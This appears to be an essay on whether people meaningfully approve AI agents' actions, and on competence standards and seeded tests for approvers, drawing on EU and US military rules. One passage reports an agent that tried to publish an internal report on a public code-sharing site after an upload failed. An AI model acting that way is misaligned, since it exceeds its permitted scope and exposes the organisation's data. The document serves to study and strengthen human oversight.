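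Some preferences don't exist until somebody asks. A person who tells an agent to book a trip may not have decided whether a direct flight is worth another $200. More capable models will probably get better at inferring what a user wants, but they can't infer a decision the user hasn't made. Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument that better-aligned AI won't make human oversight obsolete, because a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail them.

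A user can consent in advance by choosing auto mode, but that consent is weaker when auto mode is the default. According to Anthropic's documentation, terminal users see a notice once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode by default. The mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, so users have fewer chances to say what they want.

When approvals are reflexive, the people recorded as responsible have little control over the outcome. Automated review makes earlier decisions more important, such as whether to give the agent access to the live database and whether to run it without approval prompts. People can consider those decisions properly, and an organisation can record who made them. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, as it does for some hiring decisions in the UK, an automated check cannot provide it.

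Consent and responsibility are good reasons to keep an approval step only if people think about what they approve, because prompts that nobody reads provide neither.

### Approving plans instead of commands

A middle position is that people should make fewer, larger decisions. The main evidence is Anthropic's report that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests.

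The difference suggests that users pay attention to plans, since people who approved by reflex would reject almost none. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes also give users much more information than the typical prompt, which shows a raw command on a single line.

But a high rejection rate does not prove good judgement. If four in ten plans needed changes and only three in 100 commands did, a perfectly careful user would produce almost the same gap in rejection rates. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. In Claude Code, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", and a user might choose it to ask for another test or a simpler design. To find out whether people judge plans better than commands, a researcher would need to know how many rejected plans were bad and how many bad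 plans users approved.

Approving a plan also cannot catch a fault that arises in a later step, because the faulty action does not exist yet. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. A reviewer would have been right to approve the original plan, which was to put the report on the internal drive.

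Approving a plan is a good way for users to settle the goal and the general method, but something else has to check the individual steps. Experienced developers sometimes forget this limit. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

A person could review the work in batches. The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes at once, so the reviewer can see how they fit together. This catches faults that were not in the plan, but it suits only work that the reviewer can still undo.

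### Sorting actions by what is at stake

Another way to give people fewer decisions is to show them only the important ones. In a response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can sort an agent's actions. The software first blocks actions that are never allowed, then lets low-risk actions through, and sends everything else to a person. The risk depends on whether anyone can reverse the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

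Some products already reserve some decisions for a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents can read logs and edit the user's project files freely, but they must always ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. In September, Microsoft (2026) announced a similar setting for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Whoever builds an agent will be able to require approval for particular tools, such as one that makes payments. However, the approver can also approve a tool for the rest of the session, and the agent can then make every later payment in that session without asking.

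*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests a day will read each one carefully, but one who gets 500 will be approving by habit well before the end. This is plausible, but the paper's results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers. In the experiment with everyday tasks, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not improve people's decisions.

Escalation also depends on how well the software sorts actions, because a harmful action marked as low-risk never reaches the approver. If the software passes on 80% of harmful actions and the approver stops 90% of those, the approver stops 72% of the total. Sorting by tool can miss large differences in risk, since an email to one colleague and an email to 10,000 customers may use the same tool. Sorting by the agent's uncertainty misses harmful actions that the agent is wrongly confident about.

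Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice is sound, but the new default makes it harder to follow. A user whose sessions all start in auto mode has to notice when routine work becomes high-stakes and then change the setting. Rules that always force a prompt for certain actions are safer because they don't depend on anyone remembering to do this.

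Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who reviews an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. This would be impractical for routine coding, because the user is usually the only person there, but it is more realistic for a few important changes a week.

### When a machine should act almost alone

Some high-stakes decisions should not stay with a person, because a person may be too slow to make them. Despite his doubts about Patriot, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a mass ballistic missile attack. Operators who tried to follow each engagement too closely could be overwhelmed. He describes following them that closely as trusting the system too little, the opposite of the mistake Patriot crews made in 2003.

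Hawley's example of appropriate automation is Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once a person gave the go-ahead, the computer mostly controlled the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system that would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when people would have accepted very high risks. Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, but that degree of automation was imprudent for Patriot, which works lower down, in crowded airspace where the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. The Army did not properly consider this difference.

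An approval prompt can wait, so most users of AI agents don't have Safeguard's reason for leaving decisions to the machine. A better reason for them to automate routine approvals is that there are too many to consider properly. Neither reason applies to rare, irreversible actions such as deleting a live database, which can usually wait ten minutes while somebody checks.

Hawley also warns of what he calls, borrowing from Donald Norman, a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. The machine still needs human help at critical moments, but the person supervising it is no longer alert or familiar enough with the situation to help. Auto mode could put users in this position, because the automated check makes some serious mistakes and a user who has left the agent alone for hours is poorly placed to notice them.

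In Hawley's view, part of the problem with Patriot was that its automatic mode was almost all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", places where operators could influence what the system did while it still did most of the work. AI agents can have many more of these. A user can revise the plan, set a spending limit, require a pause before anything irreversible, or decide which databases the agent can open, which protects the other databases even when nobody is watching.

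## What competence standards for approvers should require

An organisation that wants a person to decide on payments or database deletions has to choose someone competent. Current rules require such people to have competence or training, but don't specify how anyone should show that they have it.

### What the law now demands

The EU's AI Act deals with competence in three articles. Article 4, which covers everyone who works with AI, used to require organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure their staff had "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An organisation could apparently comply by running a course that taught some of its approvers nothing.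 The EU explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and put an extra burden on small firms.

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Article 14 is mainly about how suppliers build them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be "enabled" to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. A supplier can enable all this even if the overseers never do it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard it would be to enforce the duty about automation bias, and argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it.

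Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Article 26 sets no test of competence and lets organisations arrange oversight in their own way. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. Even then, the Act does not say how the two people should prove their competence.

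The 2026 amendments kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed them. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Programming agents are not usually high-risk, so of the three articles, only Article 4 covers most of their approvers. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to say what counts as evidence of competence.

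American military policy has a similar gap. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase kept from the 2012 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing an opportunity to clarify the older text. The directive also calls for training and doctrine, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

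The directive sets stricter requirements for the weapon than for its operator. According to a summary from the technology vendor Carahsoft, *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the weapon must have demonstrated its performance "under realistic conditions". People who authorise or operate it must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law and the rules of engagement. None of these provisions sets a maximum error rate for operators. DefenseScoop adds that some defensive systems are exempt from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need. These include supervised systems that protect bases against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle, which seems to describe Patriot.

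### What researchers have proposed

Hsu and colleagues come closest to specifying what evidence would be enough. To show that people really approve an agent's actions, a financial firm would report how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the approval prompt shows what the action will affect and its consequences. The firm would also check the quality of a sample of reviews and run seeded tests. If the agent works alone and asks for help only when necessary, the firm would instead measure how quickly a person responds and regains control, and record what the agent does in the meantime.

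Review times and rejection rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A reviewer may take five minutes over a prompt because she is checking it or because she is away from her desk. Changes over time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Another warning sign is a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. An organisation can use these patterns to decide where to look for nominal approval, but it can find out what a reviewer misses only through seeded tests and rechecked samples.

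Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated thresholds for any of these measures. They also list as an open question whether seeded tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to keep approvers competent. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and divide long or high-stakes jobs into shifts. Approvers would learn to recognise their own fatigue, and would regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their knowledge of the field. When an approver misses a planted error, the employer could give them a break, rotate them to another task or retrain them.

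Breaks and rotations work even if the approver hasn't noticed any decline. Training people to notice their own fatigue is less promising, since most programmers who missed a hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were confident in their work. Mitchell and colleagues drew many of these ideas from research on other kinds of work and did not test them on people who approve agents' actions.

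### What an approver should have to show

Neither the laws nor these proposals amount to a complete standard. The standard below is an inference from the evidence on workload, familiarity, training and certification, and nobody has tried it as a whole. Its core requirement is to measure how often approvers reject bad actions (the catch rate) and how often they reject acceptable ones (the false rejection rate). The other requirements help approvers reach good rates or ensure that the measurements are still valid months later.

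**Field knowledge.** An approver should understand the work well enough to explain what a proposed action would change, without the agent's help. They don't need to be a leading expert, since working knowledge brought most of the benefit in Anthropic's study of programming sessions. Evidence on whether people lose this knowledge when they rely on AI is mixed, so it makes sense to recheck approvers' knowledge every year.

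An approver should know when the agent tends to go wrong and where to find evidence that does not come from the agent. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this knowledge about false missile tracks. Employers can teach it only if they record the agent's mistakes and suppliers disclose the ones they know about. Faas and colleagues note that an overseer may be an expert in the field or a specialist trained to detect AI failures. Where nobody is both, an expert and a specialist could review important actions together.

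An approver should reach a set catch rate without exceeding a set false rejection rate, both measured under a normal workload and with the usual prompts. They should be free to open files, look up commands or ask a colleague, as they would at work. The employer should set the required rates separately for each kind of action.

Competence standards should require a limit on how many prompts a person reviews in a session. The evidence does not support a single limit for everyone, because the decline after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment may not have been due to fatigue. An employer can find its own limit by planting bad proposals early and late in long sessions. If its approvers do well on the first 40 prompts and badly on the next 40, the limit should be 40. The limit should cover a person's prompts from all agents combined. Otherwise, someone who supervises five agents could face 200.

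Approvers need the **authority to refuse**, which employers can grant on paper and undermine in practice, as some managers in Poland's employment services did. Some of the planted proposals should therefore be awkward to refuse, such as a faulty payment an hour before the supplier's deadline. The employer should also check that a refusal stops the action. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the availability of a takeover button as proof of effective control. Employers should drop targets that reward the number of approvals, since they discourage refusals.

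**Retesting after changes.** Zhu and Cai treat an agent's performance as the product of the model, the software around it and its environment. New tools or a redesigned prompt can therefore make an approver's certificate out of date even if the model stays the same. In two worked examples, Hsu and colleagues let a claim about an agent's reliability expire after one month, or sooner if anything important changes. The approver's certificate should expire after the same changes, and after a long absence such as the USS Gettysburg's absence from its strike group.

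An approver who fails the test should stop approving that kind of action until they pass, but they should not lose pay or their job. Approvers who fear punishment for a missed case can protect themselves by rejecting everything doubtful, which would raise the false rejection rate.

### The arithmetic of a seeded test

An approver who stops all 29 bad actions in a test has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 90%. Someone who stops exactly 90% of bad actions has a 4.7% chance of stopping 29 in a row (0.9 to the power 29), and someone with a lower catch rate has a smaller chance. A test with 28 bad actions is slightly too short, because the chance of a perfect score at a 90% catch rate is 5.2%.

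Lower standards need fewer cases, and very high ones need far more:

| Catch rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Cases the approver must stop, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Even five cases are enough to expose most nominal approval. An approver with a catch rate of 13.6%, the average for testers in Anthropic's experiment, would stop all five about once in 21,000 attempts. An approver who stopped 76%, the average for the best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, would stop all five about one time in four.

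The 29-case test is hard on good approvers, because one slip fails them. An approver who stops 95% of bad actions, well above the standard, would still fail more than three times in four. A longer test can allow a miss or two and give the same assurance:

| Cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
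| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

Unlimited retakes would let approvers pass by luck. An approver with a true catch rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-case test on one attempt, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten. Employers should require retraining before a retake and keep failed attempts on record.

The test also has to measure false rejections. This takes little effort, since ordinary work supplies plenty of good proposals. If an approver rejects 30 of 1,000 real proposals, a colleague only has to recheck those 30.

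### What the test costs

An approver would need about 16 minutes to answer 29 planted cases at 33 seconds each, the median time with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Writing the cases and waiting for the results both take much longer. If one prompt in 50 is a planted case, an approver has to answer 1,450 prompts to complete all 29. At 50 prompts a day, that takes 29 working days, longer than the one month for which Hsu and colleagues' example claims stay valid.

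Planting bad proposals more often would make the test quicker but also easier, because people miss a smaller share of bad items when bad items are common. An afternoon test in which half the proposals are bad can show that someone recognises a bad action when looking for one, but not that they would notice a rare one during routine work.

A fully realistic test would take too long. If one real proposal in 1,000 is bad, a test with the same proportion would need 29,000 prompts, or more than two years of work at 50 a day. A reasonable compromise is to give candidates a short test with frequent bad proposals before they are appointed, then occasionally plant bad proposals in their real work. The test would exclude people who cannot recognise bad actions, and the planted proposals would gradually reveal approvers who have stopped checking.

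Employers can get results sooner by pooling cases across a team, but a pooled figure can hide a bad approver. If nine people stop every action they should and a tenth stops none, the team still averages 90%.

### Why the cases must vary

The arithmetic assumes that the planted cases are a fair sample of the bad actions an approver might meet. If all 29 are alike, a perfect score will be little evidence that the approver can catch other kinds. Hawley and colleagues raised a similar concern about overused surprises in Patriot training.

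One practical test uses six kinds of bad action, with five cases of each. The kinds might be deleting data, sending data to the wrong person, overspending, granting excessive permissions, breaking a live system, and doing something the user never requested. An approver who stops all 30 has shown a catch rate of at least 90% across this mixture and at least 50% for each kind. Showing 90% for each kind separately would take 174 cases.

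The agent's explanation should be wrong in some of the cases, so that an approver cannot pass by reading the explanations alone.

Planted cases should also be safe if the software fails to block them. Hsu and colleagues recommend proposals that are incorrect but benign. For instance, a planted payment to the wrong account can name an account that the company owns, so that the money is easy to recover.

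### Objections to certifying approvers

Nobody can certify the millions of people who use AI agents, so for ordinary users it is better to test the product. A student who asks an agent to tidy a folder will not take a 29-case test first, and shouldn't have to. A supplier can instead recruit a sample of typical users, plant bad actions, and measure how many of them people stop with each prompt design, as Hossain and colleagues did with four designs. If typical users stop few bad actions even with the best design, the supplier should not count their approval as a safeguard. An automated check, a sandbox and an undo function would protect users better.

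Small firms can make this complaint more strongly, because they may have only one person who understands the database and nobody to write the tests. The EU relaxed Article 4 partly for their sake. That was reasonable for the general AI literacy of all staff, but the case for leniency is weaker where one employee's approval is the only protection for customers' data. Suppliers or trade associations could write test cases for many firms to share, though each firm would have to adapt some of them to its own rules.

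Another objection is that approvers will learn to pass the tests without getting better at real approvals. Mitchell and colleagues say that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Approvers may learn what planted cases look like, or warn each other about them. Using new cases and keeping their timing secret helps, but cannot solve the problem entirely. An employer should therefore compare test scores with a careful recheck of real approvals. If people who do well on the tests do no better than others on real cases, the tests are measuring the wrong thing.

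Seeded tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge people's overall performance. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Employers should at least tell approvers that planted cases exist, and use the results only to decide who may approve what. Knowing this need not spoil the test, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment also knew they were being evaluated.

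Agents also change faster than certificates are renewed. If a supplier releases a new model every few weeks and approvers must retake the full test each time, they could spend more time on tests than on approvals. However, most changes do not affect everything an approver knows. An accountant still understands tax rules after a change of model, but may no longer know the agent's typical mistakes. The employer could therefore retest approvers only on the kinds of action the change affects, with perhaps five cases for each. Hsu and colleagues do not specify which changes need a full retest. For the most dangerous actions, the employer could also keep using an older version of the agent until its approvers have passed the test with the new one.

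Long military courses are a poor model for training most approvers. Approvers in offices face no enemy and don't have to decide within seconds, and their mistakes rarely kill anyone. There is also no good evidence that such courses would improve their decisions. The military record supports the more modest requirement that a test include the mistakes people are supposed to catch. The Patriot crews' main test left these out. Office workers also have more time, which makes the standard easier to meet.

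### Matching the standard to the stakes

Full certification is worth its cost only for a few kinds of action. Article 14 already requires oversight to be in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, based mainly on how hard each is to reverse. They class an internal note as reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse, and a transfer of funds as irreversible. A change to access permissions is worse still, because it can also expand what the agent can do next.

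A graded standard might look like this:

| Stakes | Example | What the approver must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low: easy to undo | Editing a project file | Nothing; an automated check and an undo function replace approval |
| Medium: costly but limited | Emailing one customer | Field knowledge, and five out of five cases for this kind of action |
| High: irreversible or affecting many people | Deleting a live database, or paying a large invoice | All the requirements above, with a catch rate of at least 90% |

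The thresholds are a matter of judgement. If ten harmful deletions a year reach an approver, one who catches 90% of them will miss one on average, and one who catches 50% will miss five. One harmful email to a customer may be tolerable, but a company that could not survive the loss of its database should not accept a 10% chance that an approver will allow its deletion. It needs a backup that the agent cannot reach, however well its approver scores.

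Two approvers can stop more bad actions than one if they make different mistakes. If each independently stops 70% of bad actions, together they stop 91%. But two people who see the same misleading prompt will often make the same mistake, and each may count on the other to read it properly. An organisation that requires two approvals should therefore test the pair together rather than assume they will stop 91%.

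In some cases nobody will pass, which may be because the prompt contains too little information, the volume is too high, or the action is too technical for anyone available. The organisation should first try to fix these problems, for example by stating the consequences in the prompt or reducing the number of requests. If approvers still fail, it should stop describing the action as under human control and classify the system as autonomous for that action. The agent should then keep access to the action only if the organisation would let it act alone, with no protection beyond technical safeguards such as spending limits, blocked commands and a tested way to reverse the damage.

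Once Article 26 applies, an organisation that uses a high-risk system will be legally required to have a competent person oversee it, even if the organisation reclassifies the system. If the organisation cannot find or train such a person, it should not use the system.
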